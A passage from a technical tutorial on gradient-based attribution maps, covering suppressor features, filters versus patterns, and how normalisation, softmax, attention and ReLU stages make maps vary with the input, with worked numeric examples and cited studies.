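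Martin and Haufe propose a score that gives carbohydrate zero importance here and still accounts for interactions. It is a variant of the Shapley value, which averages how much a feature changes the prediction over all sets of other features that might already be known. In their version, the analyst calculates what would happen if someone set those features to given values rather than just observing them. This requires a diagram of what causes what, which generally cannot be worked out from the data alone. The number of sets also grows rapidly with the number of features.

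### Units can reverse a ranking

Multiplying the previous section's raw weights (1.5, 0.2) by the features' standard deviations (2, 20) gives back (3, 4). The first feature therefore ranks higher per raw unit, while the second ranks higher per standard deviation.

Each raw weight is the amount the output changes when its feature increases by one unit. Raw weights are therefore suited to predicting the effect of a specific change, such as a sensor drifting by 5 units. Ranking features by raw weight makes sense only if their units are comparable. For example, recording a length in metres instead of millimetres changes its weight from 0.2 to 200.

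The weights (3, 4) measure how much the output changes when a feature moves by an amount typical of the training data. They are the same whether a feature is recorded in millimetres or metres, but they depend on the sample. In a population where the second feature has a standard deviation of 10, they become (3, 2) and the ranking reverses again, although the pipeline has not changed.

Patterns have units too, but their entries are converted by dividing by the features' standard deviations, whereas filter weights are multiplied by them, because a pattern entry is an amount of feature per unit of output. If the two features are uncorrelated, the pattern in raw units is (0.24, 3.2). Dividing by the standard deviations gives (0.12, 0.16), which is proportional to (3, 4). Once both are in standard deviations, the filter and the pattern can differ in direction only if the features are correlated.

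Haufe and colleagues discuss a similar choice between the covariance and the correlation of each sensor with the target. A large artefact that is only slightly related to the task can have a higher covariance than a weak brain signal that follows the task closely, although the brain signal would have the higher correlation. But correlation shrinks wherever noise is strong, and in the 64-sensor simulation the correlation map largely missed the area where the distractor overlapped with the signal. Its match with the true pattern was 0.87, lower than that of the covariance map.

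### Dependent features leave the map undetermined

Suppose x₂ = 2x₁ in all the data. Then the pipelines 3x₁ and 1.5x₂ give identical predictions, but their maps are (3, 0) and (0, 1.5). Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 3 give the same predictions, including (−1, 2) and (103, −50). Each map is exact for its own pipeline, but more data of this kind cannot distinguish between the pipelines, so the map we get depends on the fitting procedure. For instance, minimising the sum of squared weights among these solutions gives (0.6, 1.2).

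The maps can differ because the data lie on a line, and a gradient also covers directions off that line. At the input (1, 0), which never occurs in the data, the first pipeline returns 3 and the second returns 0. The difference matters if a sensor fails or the relation between the features no longer holds.

All these pipelines have the same pattern, because a pattern depends only on the features and the outputs over the dataset, which are the same for every pipeline in the family. If x₁ has variance 1, the output has variance 9 and its covariances with the two features are 3 and 6, so the pattern is (1/3, 2/3).

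The dependence is seldom exact in real data, but strong correlations have a similar effect. Haufe and colleagues report that weights often differ considerably between recordings from the same person in the same session, while the patterns stay fairly stable. They therefore consider it safer to average patterns than weights.

An analyst who wants to describe the pipeline's response rather than a pattern can use combinations of features as new coordinates. The coordinate u = (x₁ + 2x₂)/√5 runs along the line of the data, and v = (2x₁ − x₂)/√5 runs across it and is always zero in the data. The pipeline stays the same, and the analyst converts u and v back to raw features before running it. The derivative with respect to u is 3/√5, or about 1.34, for every pipeline in the family. The derivative with respect to v is about 2.68 for 3x₁ and −0.67 for 1.5x₂. The new coordinates thus separate the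 part of the map that the data determine from the part they leave open.

The same approach works for nonlinear models and for many features, usually with principal components as the coordinates. If dozens of texture measurements from a satellite image rise and fall together, one curve of the prediction along their main component is easier to understand than dozens of nearly redundant curves. This only helps if the component means something to the reader. Computing components separately for each kind of feature, such as texture and terrain, helps avoid mixtures that are hard to interpret.

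### Patterns for nonlinear pipelines

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the pattern to single predictions of nonlinear models. Their method, PatternLocal, begins with a linear approximation of the model near one input. This can be the gradient, or the result of LIME, a method that alters the input many times and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. PatternLocal then gives each training example a weight that falls with its distance from the input, and regresses each feature on the output of the linear approximation:

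aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ).

Here ỹ is the approximation's output, the covariance and variance use the distance weights, and λ is a penalty that stabilises the estimate. Gjølbye and colleagues point out that using the true labels instead of ỹ would explain the task, not the model.

An example of the method uses three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and a label that depends on the sign of s₁s₂. The model can recover this product as (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), using x₃ to remove d, so x₃ is a suppressor. The gradient of the product is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). At s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1, the gradient is (−1, 2, 3), so the suppressor has the largest weight. Multiplying this gradient by the covariance matrix of the features gives (−1, 2, 0).

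This exact zero depends on using the covariance of the whole dataset, so the neighbourhood must be wide enough to weight all the data about equally. In a very small neighbourhood, the features are nearly uncorrelated and have about the same variance, so the result is again proportional to the gradient. PatternLocal therefore has to trade off how local an explanation is against how well it removes suppressors.

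Gjølbye and colleagues tested the method on artificial 64 × 64 pixel images, in which networks classified shapes made of four blocks on a noisy background. Smoothing the noise turned background pixels into suppressors. The true map was known because only the pixels of the shapes carry information. PatternLocal did better than the other attribution methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes or when the shapes moved and rotated. With moving shapes on smoothed noise, however, simple edge detectors that don't use the model did as well or better.

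A second test used brain scans with artificial lesions. The table gives two measures of error: how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, and the share of importance that falls outside them. Lower is better for both. "Top" counts only regions with an importance above 0.9, where the maximum is 1.

| Method | Distance, all | Distance, top | Share outside, all | Share outside, top |
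|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.969 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.971 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.538 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.933 | 0.804 |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 0.185 | 0.956 | 1.000 |

When all regions count, PatternLocal is slightly better than LIME but worse than both gradient methods. When only the top regions count, PatternLocal has the smallest distance. Integrated gradients still places less of its importance outside the lesions, though its results vary widely between scans. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that people usually look only at the most important regions, but PatternLocal's advantage there depends on the threshold and the measure. They also tuned each method's settings against the true maps of a validation set. Someone explaining a model of real scans would not have such maps.

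### Does removing correlations remove suppressors?

Suppressors work through correlations between features. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested five transformations that remove these correlations before training, using 16 attribution methods on small images of the same block shapes. Three of the transformations brought the average accuracy of the explanations close to its level on uncorrelated backgrounds, but the gains varied between methods and models. Clark and colleagues conclude that decorrelating the features offers no fundamental protection against suppressors.

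In a two-feature problem, only one of the five transformations gave the suppressor zero weight. It replaces each feature with its residual after regression on the others. In the two-sensor example, this turns x₁ into x₁ − x₂ = s, and the readout then needs no weight on the second feature. But the subtraction now happens in the transformation, so mapping the weights back to the raw sensors through the transpose gives (1, −1) again. With more features, the residuals can still mix signal and noise, and on the images this transformation was among the least effective.

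Suppression may also not be the main reason maps highlight uninformative features. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs, some with a translucent watermark. In one training set the watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, in another it was on half of each, and in a third it was absent. The networks trained on the first set used the watermark. Their score for separating the classes (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class.

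Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in test images whichever training set the network had learned from. The watermark's presence in a test image explained more than 45% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The methods gave the watermark much less importance when the researchers encoded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones. This would be expected of methods that multiply by the input, such as integrated gradients, so the result may not apply to sensitivity maps such as the plain gradient, which was not among the five.

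## Which processing steps make the map change with the input?

Pipelines often begin with affine stages, such as scaling and projection, and pass the result to a nonlinear stage. Suppose the affine stages multiply the input by a matrix A and all the later stages together compute a function g, so that f(x) = g(Ax). By the chain rule, the gradient is

∇f(x) = Aᵀ ∇g(Ax).

Aᵀ is the same for every input, so any change in the map comes from ∇g, the gradient of the later stages at the values that reach them. An offset in the affine stages affects the map only by shifting those values.

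### Affine stages limit where the maps can lie

Multiplying Aᵀ by a list of numbers gives a weighted sum of the rows of A, so every local map is a weighted sum of the same rows. The set of all such sums is the row space of A.

Suppose A reduces three sensor readings to two sums, u₁ = x₁ + x₂ and u₂ = x₂ + x₃. Every map then has the form (c₁, c₁ + c₂, c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are the entries of ∇g, so the middle weight is the sum of the outer two for any g. If g multiplies the two sums, for example, the map is (2, 3, 1) at the input (1, 0, 2) and (−1, 1, 2) at (2, 0, −1). Moving the input along (1, −1, 1) changes neither sum, so the output stays the same and every map has a dot product of zero with that direction.

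If a pipeline projects 5,000 sensors onto 40 components and feeds those components to a neural network, all its maps lie in a space of at most 40 dimensions. The maps can still differ greatly, and two may even be exact opposites. With a single component, the space is a line and the pipeline is a ridge function, as in the earlier logistic regression.

If the 40 components are smooth patterns across the scalp, every map will be smooth too, even if the network's weights are random. An analyst comparing maps therefore can't treat smoothness as evidence of what the network learned.

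The limit applies only to affine stages that come before the nonlinear one. If the pipeline takes the logarithm of each sensor's reading and then projects, the chain rule divides each sensor's weight by its reading. The readings differ between sensors and between inputs, so the maps can fall outside the row space.

### Logarithms, squares and products

A stage that acts on each feature separately has a diagonal Jacobian, with one slope per feature. The slope of a logarithm at x is 1/x. For

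f = 2 log x₁ + log x₂,

the map is (2/x₁, 1/x₂). At (1, 10) it is (2, 0.1), and at (10, 1) it is (0.2, 1). The first feature has 20 times the weight of the second at one input and a fifth of its weight at the other. The signs never change, because a logarithm accepts only positive inputs and 1/x is positive for all of them.

Here the analyst can recover a constant map by treating the logarithms as the features. The map with respect to log x₁ and log x₂ is (2, 1) for every input, so a 1% rise in x₁ always adds about 0.02 to the output, and a 1% rise in x₂ adds about 0.01. However, these weights apply only to proportional changes, not to changes in raw units.

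The slope of a square is 2x, so both the size and the sign of a weight can change. Power spectra are a common case. In the earlier example with four readings, the power is a² + b², where a = x₀ − x₂ and b = x₃ − x₁. Its map is

2a × (1, 0, −1, 0) + 2b × (0, −1, 0, 1).

The recording (1, 0, −1, 0) has power 4 and the map (4, 0, −4, 0). Delaying the wave by one reading gives (0, 1, 0, −1), which has the same power but the map (0, 4, 0, −4). Delaying it by two gives (−1, 0, 1, 0), whose map (−4, 0, 4, 0) is the negative of the original. All three maps lie in the row space of the Fourier stage, but the wave's timing determines which readings get weight and with which sign. If recordings start at arbitrary moments, a map of power over the raw readings will mostly reflect when each recording started.

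When a step multiplies two features, each feature's weight is the other's value. For f = x₁x₂, the map is (1, 3) at (3, 1) and (−1, 3) at (3, −1). The weight on x₁ changes sign although x₁ is 3 at both inputs.

The slopes of smooth activation functions in neural networks also vary with the input. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, writes a network's Jacobian as a product that includes one diagonal matrix of slopes per layer, and calculates it for a tiny network with one input. The values match the activation z × sigmoid(z), often called Swish. At an input of 0.5, the two units in the first layer have slopes of about 0.74 and 0.48. At −0.5, the same formula gives 0.26 and 0.72, so the second unit now has the steeper slope. Repeating the analysis at different inputs gives what Moon describes as a family of local linear models.

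### Division by a sample's own length

Dividing by a stored number gives a constant map, but dividing by a number computed from the input itself does not. Let

f(x) = w · x / ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Changing a feature now affects the output both through its weight and through the length. The gradient is

∇f(x) = (1/‖x‖) × (w − (w · x) x / ‖x‖²).

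The term in brackets is w minus its component along x. With w = (1, 0), the map is (0.128, −0.096) at x = (3, 4) and (0.072, 0.096) at x = (4, −3).

The second feature, x₂, has zero weight in w, but its entries in the two maps are nonzero and have opposite signs. At (3, 4), raising x₂ makes the input longer, so x₁ divided by the length goes down. At (4, −3), raising x₂ brings it closer to zero and makes the input shorter, so the same ratio goes up. x₂ affects the output only by changing the divisor, but a reader could misread the signs as showing that it works against the output in one case and for it in the other.

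Multiplying all the features by the same positive number leaves f unchanged, so the slope along x is zero and the map is always perpendicular to the input. Gradient times input at (3, 4) is therefore (0.384, −0.384), which sums to zero although the output is 0.6. The same property makes the map shrink as the input grows. At (30, 40) it is (0.0128, −0.0096), a tenth of its size at (3, 4).

Language models contain many such divisions. A common one, RMSNorm, divides a list x of D numbers by its root mean square, which is its Euclidean norm ‖x‖ divided by √D. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the Jacobian of RMSNorm, which is the matrix form of the bracket above multiplied by √D/‖x‖.

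Ba, Kiros and Hinton proposed layer normalisation in *Layer Normalization* (2016) as an alternative to batch normalisation. It subtracts the mean of all the values in a layer and divides by their standard deviation σ, both computed from a single example, then applies a learned gain and bias. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) separates the subtraction, which is a fixed projection, from the rescaling, which gives every vector the same length. Of these two steps, only the rescaling makes the map change with the input.

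Leaving out the gain and the small constant ε, the derivative of output i with respect to input j is

(1/σ) × (δᵢⱼ − 1/d − zᵢzⱼ/d),

where d is the number of values, z is the normalised output, and δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. *KiteNorm* (2026) proves that the matrix in brackets is an orthogonal projection. It removes any change that shifts all the values equally, and any change that only stretches their differences from the mean.

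The four values (4, 4, 2, 2) have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, so z = (1, 1, −1, −1). The map for the first output is (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0). If the values are (4, 2, 4, 2), the mean, the standard deviation and the first output stay the same, but the map becomes (0.5, 0, −0.5, 0), with the negative weight on the third value instead of the second. Doubling all four values halves every weight in the map.

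Layer normalisation can give different inputs different maps, although its consistent behaviour makes it easy to mistake for an affine stage. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* counts it as an advantage that layer normalisation needs no batch when the network is in use, and Ba and colleagues stress that it performs the same computation during training and afterwards. These properties guarantee only that a given input always gets the same map. Batch normalisation at inference also guarantees that all inputs share one map.

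In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested how much the division matters in GPT-2, a family of language models from OpenAI, by replacing σ with a fixed average in every normalisation layer. Replacing it in all the layers at once broke the models, so they changed one layer at a time and retrained briefly after each change. The final models predicted text almost as well. On the type of text used in the retraining, the largest had a prediction loss of 2.51, compared with 2.48 for a copy that had the same retraining but kept its normalisation. On another collection of text, the altered model failed badly on a few unusual sequences.

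They then removed the output of one attention head at a time from the smallest model, just before the final normalisation, and measured the effect on the model's score for the correct next word. A common shortcut estimates this effect while holding the divisor σ at its original value. In the original model the estimates were off by 49% of the average effect, and in the altered model the error was zero. The 49% error shows that the divisor responds strongly to what passes through it, but it doesn't measure how much the gradient varies, because removing a head's entire output is a large change. Even without the division, GPT-2's map would still change with the input, because its attention and activation functions remain nonlinear.

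### Softmax and the choice of output

Classifiers usually end with a softmax, which turns one score per class into probabilities. Suppose the score for class k is affine, s_k = w_k · x + b_k. The probability of class c is

p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_k exp(s_k).

Taking logarithms gives log p_c = s_c − log Σ_k exp(s_k). The gradient of the last term is Σ_k p_k w_k, the average of all the classes' weights in proportion to their current probabilities. The gradient of log p_c is therefore w_c − Σ_k p_k w_k, and multiplying by p_c gives the gradient of the probability itself:

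∇p_c = p_c (w_c − Σ_k p_k w_k).

With two classes, this simplifies to ∇p₁ = p₁p₂(w₁ − w₂). The gradient's direction is fixed and only its size varies with the input, as with the sigmoid earlier.

With three or more classes, the direction can vary too. Let the scores be x₁ for class A, x₂ for class B and 0 for class C. The map for the probability of A is

- (0.222, −0.111) at (0, 0), where the three classes are equally likely;
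- (0.250, −0.238) at (3, 3), where A and B each have a probability of 0.49;
- (0.250, −0.002) at (0, −5), where A and C share nearly all the probability.

The weight on x₂ depends on how probable B is. At (3, 3), raising B's score takes probability mainly from A. At (0, −5), B is so unlikely that changing x₂ has little effect.

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, writes the same relation as a sum over rivals. Applied to the gradient, it reads

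∇p_c = p_c Σ_{k≠c} p_k (w_c − w_k).

So the map is a mixture of the differences between class c and each rival, with more likely rivals counting for more. If the differences point in opposite directions, the map's sign can flip from one input to another. For example, suppose there is one feature, x, and three classes with scores −x, 0 and x. The slope of the middle class's probability is about 0.10 at x = −2 and −0.10 at x = 2. The sign flipped in the same way for the irises in the first section.

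As with the log-odds earlier, explaining the score instead of the probability avoids the variation, since the map of s_c is w_c. In a deep network the scores' maps vary as well, but the choice between scores and probabilities still matters, and researchers disagree about it. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that adding the same quantity t(x) to every score changes the scores' maps by the gradient of t but leaves the probabilities and their maps unchanged.

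In the three-class example, adding 5x₁ to every score changes the map of A's score from (1, 0) to (6, 0) and the map of C's score from (0, 0) to (5, 0), but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it cannot determine the shared term, although a penalty on large weights might. Lerma and Lucas conclude that two equally good networks could have very different score maps. Their argument is mathematical, and they did not measure how much the shared term differs between networks in practice.

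When p_c is close to 1, the average Σ_k p_k w_k is close to w_c, so the gradient map for the probability nearly vanishes. In Cai's example, an image classifier identified an axolotl in a photograph with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. A heatmap based on the gradient of the probability did not highlight the animal, but one based on the score did. In another picture, with a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the score-based heatmap for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog. The probability-based heatmap did not, because the formula subtracts the map for the competing class.

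Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but allow that scores may work better for methods with vanishing gradients. They suggest log-probabilities as a third option. Using log-probabilities removes the factor p_c, but the gradient still vanishes because w_c − Σ_k p_k w_k goes to zero as p_c approaches 1. Cai adds the score to the log-probability, which keeps the map from vanishing but makes it depend on the shared term again.

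*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) provides some evidence for using scores. It tests attribution methods on networks with a planted trigger, a pattern that makes the network predict a particular class, so the important pixels are known. Gradient-based methods gave noticeably different results for scores and probabilities, and located the trigger better with scores. The gap narrowed as the number of classes grew. However, maps have uses other than finding triggers, and this result doesn't resolve the objection about the shared term.

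To explain why the classifier prefers class c to a particular rival k, the analyst can use the gradient of the score difference s_c − s_k as the map. Any term shared by the two scores cancels, and the map does not vanish merely because the classifier is confident. For affine scores, the map is w_c − w_k at every input. The analyst has to choose the rival, whereas the probability's map combines all the rivals in a weighted sum.

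### Attention

Attention combines information from different positions in a sequence, such as the words of a sentence. Its output at one position is a weighted average of "values" from all the positions. The values are fixed linear functions of the input, so attention would be affine if the weights were fixed. But the weights also depend on the input, because they come from a softmax over scores computed by comparing the current position with each of the others.

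Hankemeier and Schilling (2026), in *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention*, split the Jacobian into a value path and a weight path. The value path is the effect of changing a value while the attention weights stay fixed, and the weight path is the effect of changing the attention weights. Both depend on the input, because the value path contains the current attention weights and the weight path contains their derivatives.

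A small example has two positions with one number each, and each number is both the score and the value of its position. The output is

h = αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂, with α = sigmoid(x₁ − x₂).

At (1, 1), the two positions get equal attention and the map is (0.5, 0.5). At (2, 0), the first position's attention weight α is 0.88. The value path gives (0.88, 0.12) and the weight path adds (0.21, −0.21), for a total of (1.09, −0.09). Raising x₂ slightly therefore lowers the output, even though x₂ has a positive weight in the average, because it shifts attention weight away from the larger number. A frozen map, which holds the attention weights at their values for one input, would include only the value path.

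The weight path is not always this large. *Echo* (2026) derives the exact derivative of an attention output with respect to the query, the part of the comparison that comes from the current position. One factor of this derivative is the softmax derivative, which goes to zero as attention concentrates on a single position. In the example, the map at (10, 0) is almost exactly (1, 0). *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) treats the weight path as negligible in long sequences, assuming that attention is spread about evenly over many positions. Neither case covers attention divided between a few positions, where the softmax derivative is largest.

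### Rectifiers divide the inputs into regions

The slope of a ReLU (also called a rectifier) is either 1 or 0, so the map of a ReLU network stays the same as long as the same units are on and changes abruptly when a unit switches on or off.

Take a network with two hidden units:

f = 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The first unit contributes (2, −2) to the map when it is on, and the second contributes (1, 1). There are four on/off patterns:

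| Units that are on | Example input | Map | Formula for f in this region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (2, 0) | (3, −1) | 3x₁ − x₂ − 1 |
| Second only | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| Neither | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| First only | (0.5, 0) | (2, −2) | 2x₁ − 2x₂ |

The lines x₁ = x₂ and x₁ + x₂ = 1 divide the plane into four regions, one for each pattern. The network is affine within each region, so its map is exact for any step that stays inside but may not be exact for a step that crosses a boundary. Going from (0.5, 0) to (2, 0) raises the output by 4, from 1 to 5, but calculating the rise from the map at the start gives only 3. The difference arises because the second unit switches on at x₁ = 1 and raises the weight on x₁ from 2 to 3. The weight on x₂ also changes between regions, in both size and sign.

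ReLU networks are piecewise affine functions. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) defines these as functions that are affine on each of finitely many polytopes, shapes with flat sides, which together cover the input space. Networks with leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs instead of zero, are also piecewise affine. In a ReLU network with several hidden layers, the Jacobian contains one diagonal matrix of zeros and ones per layer, and each region is the set of inputs that produce the same zeros and ones in every layer.

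Max pooling also gives a piecewise affine function. It passes on the largest value in a small window, so its derivative is 1 for that value and 0 for the others. For the window (3, 5, 2, 4), the map is (0, 1, 0, 0). If the first value rises to 6, the map becomes (1, 0, 0, 0). The position of the 1 therefore depends on the input. Average pooling would give (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) for any window of this size.

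A network with n rectifiers has at most 2ⁿ regions, one for each on/off pattern, but *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) notes that many networks cannot reach this limit. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so three units in one hidden layer with two input features cannot produce all eight patterns.

Different patterns can also give the same function. In the earlier example ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the pattern changes at zero but the map does not. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) therefore distinguishes activation regions, where the pattern stays the same, from affine regions, where the function stays the same. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) defines an affine region as a maximal connected set on which the network is affine. Affine regions are the relevant ones for deciding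 whether the map changes, but counting them can still overstate the number of different maps. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has three affine regions, and its slope is zero in two of them.

Listing every region and its map would describe a network completely. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) does this for a small network that divides the plane into three regions, but calls it "wildly impractical" in general because the number of regions grows so fast. In experiments on trained networks, the number of regions typically grew as the number of rectifiers raised to the power of the number of input features.

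The constant in each region's formula changes along with the map. In *Instance-wise Linearization of Neural Network for Model Interpretation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how much each contributes to classification. They wrote the network's scores for each image as Wx + b, using the W and b of that image's region, and then classified the image using Wx alone or b alone.

| Network and images | Wx + b | Wx only | b only |
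|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 99.2% | 99.3% | 16.0% |
| ResNet-18, small photographs in ten classes | 92.2% | 18.2% | 87.6% |

The map times the image was enough for the digits, but the constants alone gave nearly the full accuracy for the photographs. These constants contain information about the image because they depend on which units the image switches on. The gradient leaves them out, so in a network like this ResNet, the difference between the outputs for two images from different regions may depend little on either image's map.

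A rectifier network's map is constant within each region only if every other step in the network is affine or piecewise affine. Convolutions, average pooling and batch normalisation with stored statistics meet this condition. The map generally varies within a region too if the network includes a softmax or layer normalisation, or if a smooth activation such as Swish replaces the rectifiers.

### Steps that look alike

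The table pairs steps that have a constant map with similar ones that do not.

| Constant map | Changing map | Derivative of the step with the changing map | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling by stored training statistics | Dividing by the sample's own length | Weights minus their part along the input, divided by the length | Size, sign and ranking |
| Fourier transform | Power spectrum | Cosine and sine rows, multiplied by twice the recording's own coefficients | Size, sign and ranking |
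| Batch normalisation at inference | Layer normalisation | A projection that depends on the input, divided by its standard deviation | Size, sign and ranking |
| Average pooling | Max pooling | 1 for the largest value, 0 for the rest | Ranking |
| Difference between two affine class scores | Probability of one class among three or more | p_c (w_c − Σ_k p_k w_k) | Size, sign and ranking |
| Average over positions with fixed weights | Attention | Value path plus weight path | Size, sign and ranking |

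## Is an exact linear description of one prediction the same thing as its gradient?

In the attention example of the previous section, the output at (2, 0) is 1.76. Freezing the attention weights at their values for that input gives the map (0.88, 0.12), and multiplying this map by the input returns 1.76. The gradient is (1.09, −0.09), and multiplying it by the input gives 2.18. The gradient describes how the output responds to a small change in the input, whereas the frozen map describes how the output is made up. Several recent methods use frozen maps in place of gradients, so readers need to know which of the two a heatmap shows.

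Many networks have frozen maps because their stages can take the form

F(x) = L(x)x + b,

where L(x) is a matrix that depends on the input and b is a fixed offset. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, write every component of a vision transformer this way. (A vision transformer classifies an image by cutting it into patches and combining them with attention.)

| Stage | The matrix L(x) | What depends on the input |
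|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | The layer's weights | Nothing |
| ReLU | Diagonal, with 1 for units that are on and 0 for the others | Which units are on |
| Swish, z × sigmoid(z) | Diagonal, with sigmoid(z) for each unit | The sigmoids |
| Layer normalisation | The matrix that subtracts the mean, divided by σ | σ |
| Attention | Fixed value weights, combined across positions | The attention weights |

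The analyst freezes a stage by computing its matrix L at one input and treating L as a constant. The product of the frozen matrices of all the stages is the frozen map of the pipeline.

### The product rule

The gradient differs from the frozen map because L changes when the input changes. Take a small step h. The matrix becomes approximately L(x) + L′(x)[h], where L′(x)[h] is the change in the matrix that the step causes. Multiplying this by x + h and dropping the term that contains h twice gives

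F(x + h) − F(x) ≈ L(x)h + L′(x)[h]x.

The term L(x)h applies the frozen matrix L(x) to the step h. The term L′(x)[h]x applies the change in that matrix to the whole input x. Wróbel and colleagues call L(x) the effective transformation and L′(x)[h]x the operator variation.

With one feature, the difference follows from the ordinary product rule. If we write x² as x times x and freeze one factor at x = 3, the slope is 3, and 3 × 3 reproduces the output of 9. The gradient is 6 because it also includes the effect of changing the factor we froze, which adds another 3.

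The earlier example f = w · x/‖x‖, with w = (1, 0), shows the same difference with two features. At x = (3, 4), ‖x‖ is 5, so the frozen map is w/5.

| At (3, 4) | Weights | Weights times input |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen map | (0.2, 0) | 0.6 |
| Changing term | (−0.072, −0.096) | −0.6 |
| Gradient | (0.128, −0.096) | 0 |

The frozen map reproduces the output of 0.6, but it poorly predicts how the output changes with the input. Raising x₂ from 4 to 5 lowers the output by 0.086. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.096, and the frozen map predicts no change. Doubling both features leaves the output at 0.6, but the frozen map predicts 1.2.

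Inputs can have the same frozen map but different gradients. Every input of length 5 has the frozen map (0.2, 0), but the gradient is (0.072, −0.096) at (4, 3) and (0.072, 0.096) at (4, −3). The map reproduces the output everywhere on this circle, but we could conclude that the gradient term from the map changing with the input is zero only if the same map held throughout an open set.

### Many maps reproduce the same output

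A map has one unknown weight per feature, but reproducing one output gives only one equation for those weights. At (3, 4), the maps (0, 0.15) and (0.072, 0.096) also give 0.6. The second map is the input multiplied by 0.6/25, which is the output divided by the input's squared length, and the same method works for any function at any nonzero input. Exact reconstruction therefore shows that the analyst did the arithmetic correctly, but not that the weights are a good explanation.

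Choosing to freeze the length and leave w · x free singles out (0.2, 0). That choice is natural for a normalisation stage but harder to defend when two features multiply each other. For x₁x₂ at (3, 1), freezing x₂ gives the map (1, 0) and freezing x₁ gives (0, 3). Both reproduce the output of 3, but they rank the features in opposite orders. The gradient is (1, 3) and involves no such choice.

Attention multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input. The methods below freeze the weights and let the values vary. This convention is sensible because the attention weights then act like the fixed weights of an average, but a frozen map of a network with attention still depends on it.

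### When the gradient does reproduce the output

In a ReLU network, the frozen map equals the gradient wherever the gradient exists. A ReLU's matrix contains only zeros and ones, which stay constant within a region, so the term that accounts for changes in the matrix is zero.

If the network also has no offsets, its gradient times the input equals its output. Srinivas and Fleuret prove this from the way such a network scales. Multiplying the input by a positive number k multiplies every value in the network by k, and so f(kx) = k f(x). More generally, suppose that f(kx) = kᵐf(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to k and setting k = 1 gives

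∇f(x) · x = m f(x).

Rectifier networks without offsets have m = 1. Division by the input's length has m = 0, which is why gradient times input summed to zero in the table above. Power at one frequency has m = 2. For example, the recording (1, 0, −1, 0) has power 4 and gradient (4, 0, −4, 0), so gradient times input sums to 8, twice the power.

Offsets break the equality. The two-unit network from the previous section was

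f = 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

At (2, 0), its gradient is (3, −1). The gradient times the input is 6, but the output is 5 because the second unit's offset contributes −1.

Srinivas and Fleuret recover the exact output by giving the offsets their own attributions. If b is the list of all the offsets in a rectifier network, then

f(x) = ∇ₓf · x + ∇_b f · b.

The formula follows from the same scaling argument, because multiplying the input and all the offsets by k multiplies the output by k. The two parts together are called the full gradient. In the example, the slope of the output with respect to the second unit's offset is 1, so the formula gives 6 + 1 × (−1) = 5. At (0.5, 0) that unit is off, so the slope for its offset is 0 and the features account for the whole output of 1.

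For the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero assigns the whole output of 1 to x. The full gradient assigns nothing to x and the whole output to the first 1 in the formula, which is an offset. Both sets of attributions sum to the output, but they differ because integrated gradients explains a change from a baseline, while the full gradient divides the output between the input and the network's constants and needs no baseline.

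The constants can be large. Srinivas and Fleuret also count the stored means of batch normalisation as offsets, and observe that these are often much larger than the explicit offsets. This fits the ResNet result in the previous section, where the constants alone classified photographs almost as accurately as the whole network.

The formula extends to smooth activations by treating whatever the gradient misses as an implicit offset. The total is then correct by definition, but it may explain little. For w · x/‖x‖, the whole output of 0.6 would count as an implicit offset.

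In a convolutional network, each filter adds its offset at every position, so the offsets' contributions form images. *FullGrad*, Srinivas and Fleuret's heatmap, takes the absolute values of these contributions and of gradient times input, rescales each resulting image and adds them up. When they blacked out the pixels that each method ranked lowest, an image classifier's output changed least with FullGrad's ranking. But the heatmap's entries no longer sum to the output, because of the absolute values and rescaling.

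### No map of the features can be both complete and constant within regions

The full gradient has one entry per feature and one per offset. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that a map with only one entry per feature cannot, in general, have both of two attractive properties:

- completeness, in the strict sense that one formula recovers the output from the map and the input, for every function and every input;
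- weak dependence on the input, meaning that within each region of a piecewise affine function, the map depends only on that region's weights and constant.

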